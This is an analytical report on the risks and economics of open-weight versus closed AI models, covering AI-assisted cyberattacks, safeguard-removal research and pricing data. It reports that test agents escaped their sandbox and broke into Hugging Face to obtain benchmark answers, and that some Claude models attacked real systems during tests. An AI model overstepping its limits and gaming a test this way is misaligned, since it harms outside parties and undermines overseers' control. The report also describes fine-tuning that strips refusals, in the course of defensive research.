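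The techniques were familiar. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. It contained keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and the agents used them to read people's mail. A skilled hacker could have done the same by hand, but not against so many organisations at once. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's view that such tools let "small teams" scale up their intrusions quickly.

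A few weeks earlier, someone had used ARTEX against South Korean banks. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, along with GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6. The attacker targeted at least nine banks, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Shinhan Bank lost the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* also reports a breach affecting 40,000 people at Yegaram Savings Bank.

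If one thief did all this, as CrowdStrike suspects, AI let that person operate on the scale of a team. But neither case shows that the attackers needed open weights, because DeepSeek also sells access through an API and it is unclear whether either attacker ran the model on their own machines. If they used the API, keeping the weights private would have made no difference, and DeepSeek could have closed their accounts.

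Another campaign is more likely to have used downloaded weights. The security company Kaspersky described Chinese-speaking hackers who attacked schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security says the language model ran on the attackers' own control server, which would mean they had the weights, but does not name the model. The attackers broke in by hand and spent about a day exploring the network. After they installed an AI agent, they needed three to four days to take over the accounts that control the whole network.

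According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so attackers who choose DeepSeek have reasons other than compatibility. In The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 says that Western models are "highly sought-after" but take much more effort to get around. TeamT5 had seen no attack with Kimi K3, although it is more capable. Its researchers think K3 costs too much for hackers to run.

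At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, which at AISI's rates would cost about $17 with V4 Pro or $1,190 with Opus. Two hundred such intrusions would cost roughly $3,300 or $238,000. These estimates are rough because the mix of tokens differed from AISI's test and most intrusions were probably smaller. A government could pay either sum, but a lone criminal probably could not pay the higher one.

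So far, open-weight models have mainly done work for attackers cheaply and with few refusals, without giving them new methods. The number of attacks seems to be rising quickly. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. TeamT5 says that state-linked Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the groups may also have hired more people.

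### What closed models have done

Criminals misuse closed models too, through ordinary accounts. The Straits Times reports that a small company selling hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The company had copied an employee's message database and asked the chatbot to help build a tool to decrypt it.

The South Korean attacker worked partly in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it to ask where people sell stolen Korean data. The attacker also ran GLM-5.3 and Grok through Claude Code, so Claude may not have answered every request.

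Closed models have also broken into outside systems without anyone telling them to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had given the models internet access. Australia said in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics website in June.

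Rohit Nambiar, a Google threat analyst, said of the ARTEX campaigns that there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. That may be true of criminals and spies, but the closed models that broke out of their tests came much closer to hacking on their own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious of these break-ins hit Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that restrict the public version. The test environment was supposed to let the models install software but not reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) says the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

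OpenAI's later technical report gives the sequence of events:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software server, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
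| 8 July | Agents get out to the internet through another flaw in the same kind of server. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to Hugging Face and tells the company. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. |

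The agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of a group of servers, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets.

Hugging Face had noticed the attack with help from its own AI monitoring. Its engineers then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, so they gave the log to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The models' filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. None of the stolen passwords and keys in the log had to leave its systems.

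Both sides of the debate can cite this case. Closed weights did not prevent the attack, and Hugging Face needed a Chinese model with published weights to investigate it. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the limits on closed models, which are meant to make people safer, may be making them less safe.

On the other hand, the attack shows what a very capable model can do with its filters off, and anyone could run a downloaded model of the same strength without filters. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It also shut down the research model afterwards, which nobody could do to a model whose weights were in circulation.

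Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready on one's own servers before an attack, but it does not treat the episode as an argument against filters on hosted models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams. Joining before July would probably have solved the problem of blocked requests, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the attacker's data to OpenAI.

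### Hacking: who gains from broad access

Open-weight models caught up with closed ones first at finding flaws and reconstructing intrusions, the tasks that take up much of defenders' time. Attackers often also need to turn a flaw into a working attack. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, all eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77.2 and 84.5 percent. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

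GLM-5.2 was far behind at building attacks. So in June 2026, the best open-weight model gave defenders nearly the best help available, but gave attackers much less. This became less reassuring within two months, when GLM-5.3 cut the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench from 52 points to 22, by Z.ai's figures.

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone also has to write a fix for each real flaw and users have to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Vapor Panda's success in Greece depended on old keys, which the organisation could have replaced without any AI.

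Broad access therefore helps organisations with staff to act on a model's findings, such as Hugging Face. It probably harms those that are slow to update their software and passwords, because attackers can now try to break into many more such organisations. Closed weights give defenders a head start, which AISI calls a "short window", but this does little for organisations that do not use it.

Models at the level of GLM-5.2 seem to help defenders at least as much as attackers, and the closed models' filters strengthen the case for an open alternative. The case for publishing weights is weaker for models that reliably build complete attacks, as the best closed ones increasingly do. Security companies could improve the evidence by recording which model each attacker used and whether it ran on the attacker's own machines or through an API.

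### Biology: a different balance

The argument that open weights help a broad range of defenders is much weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Every organisation with a computer has to defend it, so millions of people need help, more than any company could vet. Far fewer people design vaccines, run disease surveillance or screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and most of them work for institutions that developers can identify. Developers could give most of these people staged access without publishing the weights, though this would leave out some ordinary biologists.

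Vaccines take far longer to produce than software fixes, so if an open-weight model did give a novice real help with a dangerous virus, publishing the model would favour the attacker for months or years.

It is unknown whether any current open-weight model gives such help. CAISI's test measured willingness to answer, and Anthropic's work on gene-therapy viruses concerned its own closed models. The lack of known cases of biological misuse is only weakly reassuring, because someone who asks a downloaded model about a virus at home doesn't leave the kind of evidence that hackers do. Hackers leave traces on the networks they attack, and CrowdStrike pieced together the South Korean case from files on the attacker's own servers.

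## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests or close accounts, so the only usual safeguard left is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo that training, according to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Harmless fine-tuning can weaken it too, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records may damage this safeguard by accident. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. They got every model to answer harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability.

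Researchers have therefore looked for protections that are built into the weights and cost more to undo.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

One approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

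1. A program checks each document for words from a list that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92 percent of documents pass and go straight into the training data.
2. A small AI classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges dangerous.

In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had caught. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

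The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge but did no better than guessing on one test of risky biology. The team then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. After 10,000 steps, their scores on risky biology were still low, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This is the best result so far for any safeguard on open weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which a criminal group could easily afford. Casper and colleagues, whose paper shares its first two authors with *Deep Ignorance*, concede that thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars. They do not know whether finding the right training text would delay attackers longer.

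Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

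O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for an agent that reads hundreds of papers and turns them into a plan. Casper and colleagues knew of no test on large models that compared a filtered model with web search against one trained on the subject.

Other developers' results are mixed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which filtering pretraining data removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, and found that the model did about as well on biology as a similar one trained on the full datasets.

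Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That makes it more promising for virology than for hacking, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to break into a program as to write and repair one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises the concern that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

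### Training that makes harmful behaviour hard to restore

A developer can also train a finished model to withstand later tampering. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning*, researchers from Tsinghua University, Georgia Tech and two other institutes describe a method called PATCHER:

1. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful examples for many steps, as an attacker would.
2. They subtract the original weights from the copy's. The difference records what the attack changed.
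3. They train the original to give safe answers even with that difference added to its weights.
4. They start again from the improved model.

Earlier methods simulated a new attack for every training step, which took so much computation that they could use only short attacks. PATCHER reuses each attack many times, so it can use longer ones.

In the main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the protection depended heavily on the attacker's choice of examples. After one attack, a model with ordinary safety training complied with 56 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the PATCHER model complied with 18 percent. After an attack with different examples, the rates were 76 and 71 percent. An attacker can try several sets of examples and keep whichever works best.

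PATCHER also protects only the refusals, so the underlying knowledge stays in the weights. "Unlearning" methods try to remove that knowledge, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, notes that attackers have reversed some of the best of these methods by training the model on ten unrelated examples. Casper and colleagues observe that researchers often report resistance to thousands of training steps or examples, while outside testers usually break the same kinds of defence within several hundred steps. They conclude that anyone with enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this slow and expensive.

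### Keeping risky abilities in a part that can be withheld

Filtering has a commercial drawback. A company that wants to sell virology help to vetted laboratories and publish a model without it would have to train two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a way to do both with one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, an American company, and they collaborated with Anthropic. Their method is called GRAM:

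1. Before training, they add a small extra block of weights, or module, to each layer for every risky subject.
2. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology modules together. Training always adjusts the modules, but adjusts the general weights only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the modules.
3. When the model trains on general text, the software occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works equally well with or without it.
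4. To withhold virology, the developer deletes its modules.

The researchers tested deleting modules from a model with 800 million weights, using four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. This worked about as well as filtering and took a fifth as much training to produce five versions of the model.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, a relevant test because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. After GRAM deleted a subject, the model predicted text on it as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. The figure for filtering was 85 percent, because the filter had let the unlabelled risky text through. Even with GRAM, though, the model still knew much of the subject.

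The gap between the full model and the stripped one widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which is some evidence against the worry that filtering fails in bigger models. However, the larger stripped models were still better at the forbidden subject than the smaller ones, and an attacker cares about absolute ability. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, 64 times as many as the largest model tested.

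GRAM has also been tested only against a weak attack, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that with much more data or computing power an attacker could partly recover the missing abilities, even from a filtered model. They don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

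### Testing for the worst case: gpt-oss

Since safeguards can fail, a developer can instead test how dangerous the model would be without them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as harmful as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with good engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

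The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it further on specialist questions and on finding errors in laboratory instructions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

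| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge for making biological threats | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of a biological threat | Worse | About level with all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
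| Four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About level | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available from open models but would not advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

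OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison probably underestimated what attackers could get from the others and overstated how much gpt-oss added. But it may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because the team used small training sets and simple tools and did not try adding back the biology text that had been filtered out. OpenAI was also judging its own release, though SecureBio helped run some of the biology tests.

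The conclusion applies to gpt-oss and the models of August 2025. The part about hacking is clearly out of date, because a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step network attack and GLM-5.3 built working exploits in about one attempt in eight. The part about biology is not evidence about later models, which start from a higher level. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods.

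GLM-5.3 also suggests that attackers could gain more from further training than OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss indicated. Extra hacking practice barely improved gpt-oss, but later training alone more than doubled Z.ai's scores on exploitation benchmarks between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, according to the *GLM-5.3* model page. A state might be able to match Z.ai's engineers, though a criminal group could not easily do so. Tests of a released model should therefore assume a stronger attacker than OpenAI did.

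The method is still useful, but few developers seem to use it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found tampering tests only for gpt-oss. Some developers may have run such tests without reporting them.

### What Chinese developers did in 2026

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it worked on the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and then published the weights under the MIT License.

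The delay gave some defenders a head start, but two weeks is little time for software makers to write fixes and for users to install them. It also did nothing to limit the model after its release, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people used or changed it. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected, though Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities. Both can be true if training the model to find flaws also made it better at exploiting them, which would suggest that it is hard to teach a model only the defensive skills.

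Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot AI had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both steps followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights.

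Reducing a model's ability is better than adding refusals, but how much it protects depends on the method. If a developer leaves attack material out of the training data, an attacker has to supply it. If the developer instead trains the finished model to perform badly, the ability may come back after a little fine-tuning. Ding and Anderson give no scores from before and after the changes, or from attempts to reverse them, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack material balances cost and effectiveness well, but no current method can eliminate the risk.

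### Duties for developers, hosts and users

Concordia AI and Z.ai propose sorting models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because even maliciously altered copies would pose an acceptable risk.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by admitting only vetted researchers or offering an API first.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

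They argue that an open-weight model should leave the green zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one would, because its developer cannot step in later. Developers should filter training data, simulate tampering, test again after any major change, and check whether a series of individually acceptable releases has raised the total risk.

After a model's weights are released, the sites that host models and the companies that build on them have most of the remaining control. The framework recommends that they check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Businesses that adapt a model need their own safety procedures, because the original developer's procedures do not come with the weights. These measures apply to people who use hosted services, but not to anyone running a private copy.

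The framework's weakness is that it leaves the boundaries between zones to an overall judgement. It presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but does not place the model in a zone. That example serves the interests of Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework. Publishing the model would be hard to justify under a strict reading of the green test, because an altered copy can build attacks on real software.

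Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems. Developers do not know which training text produces which abilities, or how to separate attack skills from defence skills. Nobody has agreed on how strong a simulated attacker should be. Altered copies are difficult to trace because ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can erase a model's hidden identifying marks. The researchers ask developers to publish their safety methods and test results along with their weights, but admit that companies have little commercial reason to do this work.

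### Whether any method is good enough today

No published method would make it safe to release a model that can already give a novice serious help with a biological weapon or reliably build attacks on well-defended systems. People with the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals, and they can remove hardened refusals with the right examples. Unlearning mostly hides the model's knowledge instead of erasing it. Delaying the release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the model less dangerous.

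A more realistic option is to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability, by filtering its training data or deleting a module, and keep the full version for vetted users. This looks most promising for biology, where a developer can leave out much of virology without ruining the model for other work, and much less promising for hacking.

Even for biology, the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people now download. A convincing test would give an independent team a filtered model of several hundred billion weights, web search, and at least the budget that OpenAI assumed, and ask the team to restore the missing abilities. The team would need biologists to judge whether the restored model would help a novice in a laboratory, since multiple-choice scores cannot show that.

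## Price, use and commercial advantage

Developers also consider money when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Anthropic's income depends on keeping its newest models closed, while DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng sees little value in secrecy. By late 2026 there was enough data on prices and use to test both views, though most of it came from companies that sell access to models.

### How much cheaper open-weight models are

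American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, according to Uren (2026) in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. This figure, the one most often quoted, comes from the November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. It is the extreme case, comparing an expensive American model with a very cheap Chinese one.

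Typical differences are much smaller. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) compared frontier models' list prices, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median open-weight model was about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 percent cheaper. GPT-5.2 was seven months old by then, and a comparison with Anthropic's Fable would have shown a far wider gap.

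Much of the price difference comes from a model's size, not its openness. According to longform.social, a US commission cited Nvidia research in which small models did most of the routine steps in an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Closed companies sell small models too. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that OpenAI's two premium models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, brought in nine times as much money as its small models, Luna and Nano, on less than half as many tokens. The premium models therefore cost more than 18 times as much per token, although all four models are closed.

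Customers also rarely pay the list price. OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account. Its head of insights found that they paid 43 to 89 percent less than the list price for three popular open-weight models (Walker, 2026, *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*). Much of the difference comes from caching, because an agent sends the same long context again at every step, and hosts charge a small fraction of the normal price for text they have already processed. The host with the lowest list price was often not the cheapest to use.

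Shares of spending give a better idea of what people actually pay. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs a gateway similar to OpenRouter. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 56 percent of its tokens and accounted for 14 percent of spending. An open-weight token therefore cost, on average, a quarter of the gateway's average price (14 / 56 = 0.25). A closed one cost nearly twice the average price (86 / 44 ≈ 1.95), or about eight times as much as an open-weight token. The table applies the same calculation to figures from Walker, TechCentral.ie and an earlier edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026).

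| Gateway and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price per token, as a multiple of open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | At least 9.8 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| OpenRouter, early autumn 2026 | About 60% | 26% | 4.3 |

So customers on these gateways paid roughly four to ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. Moving all their work to open models would not save them that much, because they already send the easy tasks to cheap models. Failed requests also have to be retried. In Walker's example, a request that costs $1.00 and succeeds 80 percent of the time costs $1.25 per successful answer. A model that charges an eighth as much per request and succeeds half the time would cost $0.25 per successful answer, provided that someone notices the failures.

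The House committees did not estimate the cost of running a model privately. Only the weights are free, though Uren writes that companies can do this "for free". Renting a server with eight chips would cost $384 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for its own training. By Walker's figures, open-weight tokens on OpenRouter cost an average of about 6 cents per million, so $384 would buy more than 6 billion tokens there. A company that needs fewer than that each day would pay more to run the model privately, though the added privacy or control may justify it.

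### What the figures on use leave out

OpenRouter publishes its traffic data, so most claims about adoption rely on it. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, December 2025) covers more than 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2 percent of the service's tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent at their peak in 2025, averaging 13 percent for the year. By August 2026, according to Uren, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, handled 60 percent of the tokens Americans requested there.

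News reports often treat these as shares of the whole market, as in the headline *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025). But OpenRouter handles only 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens, according to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show. Companies that have settled on Claude or GPT usually buy directly from the developer instead of through OpenRouter, so open-weight models look more popular there than they are overall.

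Free models distort the figures further, because someone testing a free model takes little revenue from its rivals but counts as much as a paying customer. *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超* (一色, 2026) lists the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in early September. Eight were Chinese, and two of the ten were free. In late August, a free model called Ox Alpha, whose developer was secret, had reportedly taken first place within days, with 17.5 trillion tokens in a week. OpenRouter handled about 115 trillion tokens a week in total at the time.

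OpenRouter also misses much open-weight use, which makes that use look smaller than it is. Its data excludes models that companies run on their own machines, so the House committees warn that it could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. In November, *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the hosting company Fireworks was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customers who had adapted a model to their own needs. OpenRouter's total traffic in late September was about 23 trillion a day. Lambert calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

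The well-known claim that 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese models misstates a 2025 remark by Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Casado said that 80 percent of the startups pitching to the firm with open models used Chinese ones. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports his later explanation that only 20 to 30 percent of applicants used open models at all, so 16 to 24 percent of all applicants used Chinese ones. The same article still opens with the 80 percent claim, and a letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models.

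Larger companies seem to have moved more slowly. About one in eight of the enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway ran at least one open-weight model in production in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The figure covers only customers of one service that makes switching easy, so it is weak evidence about big companies in general. That month, open-weight models handled 29 percent of the gateway's tokens, which suggests that a fairly small number of customers used them heavily.

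Other figures measure what developers try out. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading library of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*, as cited by Sequoia Capital. Developers prefer to build on Qwen, but an adapted model may have thousands of users or none.

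### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House committees examined three American companies in detail, using documents, briefings and written answers, and call them illustrative. Airbnb's chief executive had already praised Alibaba's Qwen in public, so the cases cannot show how widely American companies use Chinese models, but they show what companies use the models for and who gets paid.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support on a US provider's computers. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to Bot Mutiny. Speed matters in this high-volume work, and few requests need a frontier model. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". But the 13 models it used in 2025 included closed ones from OpenAI and Google.

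DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models for more than trivial use, a threshold it set at $5,000 per family in computing and serving costs. Based on these figures alone, the total cost could have been as low as $125,000. DoorDash said it could replace most of these models almost immediately, though replacing one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

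Both cases weaken the argument that cheap models make companies careless. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said businesses would ignore security to save money. DoorDash told the committees investigating it that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that model files have not changed, and uses several overlapping controls.

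Anysphere built Composer 2, the model behind its main product, the coding tool Cursor, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Anysphere's use of Kimi became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. In August 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor in a deal that valued it at $60 billion, Mint reports. SpaceX acquired Cursor's customers and engineers as well as Composer 2, but the American company still did well by adding its own training and product to weights that a Chinese laboratory had paid to develop.

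Cursor has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It has an alternative in SpaceX's Grok models, which it has helped to train. Advocates of open weights promise customers control over their suppliers, but this also means that a developer such as Moonshot AI cannot stop a customer such as Cursor from leaving.

### Why closed companies' revenue kept growing

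Closed companies grew quickly over the same period. Cloutier and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning its current rate of sales extended over a full year, was above $65 billion. Nearly all of it had come since the company made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. The spending commitments in Anthropic's filing to sell shares imply sales of about $32 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so the August estimate is roughly double that. Growth slowed in the third quarter, though from a very high rate.

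The open-weight market looks small beside Anthropic's revenue. OpenRouter handled 164 trillion tokens a week in late September at an average of 14 cents per million, which comes to about $23 million a week, or $1.2 billion a year. Open-weight models took 26 percent of that, around $310 million. Fireworks and other hosts earn additional revenue, but by this rough estimate all spending through OpenRouter, on both open and closed models, was less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

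Open-weight models can account for most of the tokens on a gateway without reducing closed developers' revenue if total use grows fast enough. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on a closed model, and a year later it has ten times as much work for AI. It keeps the hardest 10 percent on the closed model and sends the rest to an open-weight model at a tenth of the price per token. The closed model's share of the company's tokens has dropped from 100 to 10 percent, but its developer still earns $100,000 a month. The hosts of the open-weight model earn $90,000 a month for work that the company might not have done at the higher price.

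Walker's figures for real customers show the same pattern. Large organisations on OpenRouter used 5.1 times as many tokens as before and spent 2.4 times as much. Startups built around AI used 18 times as many and spent 5.1 times as much. Total spending rose in both groups even though the price per token fell by more than half.

Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway also held up as open-weight models spread. The open-weight share of tokens rose from about 11 to 56 percent between April and August 2026. Anthropic received at least 61 percent of spending in every month from December 2025 on, and 64 percent in August. In July, according to Vercel, it received 65 percent of spending on 30 percent of tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times everyone else's.

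The other closed developers lost share. In June Anthropic took 61 percent of the spending and open-weight models less than 4 percent, which left at least 35 percent for everyone else. By August that share had fallen to 22 percent. Total spending was growing, by 37 percent in July alone, so a smaller share did not necessarily mean less money. But open-weight models seem to threaten the company with the third-best closed model more than the company with the best.

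A closed company can also lose its lead to another closed company. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of combined spending on its own and OpenAI's models fell from about 80 percent at the start of 2026 to about half by September. On Vercel's gateway, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models two days after it appeared, although it cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers pay a high price for a better model and move when another one overtakes it, so keeping weights closed protects a company only while its models remain among the best.

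Users of an expensive model can also switch to a cheaper one from the same company. The share of spending on Vercel's gateway that went to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 13.2 percent in July to 4.9 percent in August, and nine in ten teams that had used it cut back. More of them moved to Anthropic's Opus 5, which costs about half as much, than to any other model. Anthropic kept most of these customers but earned less per token.

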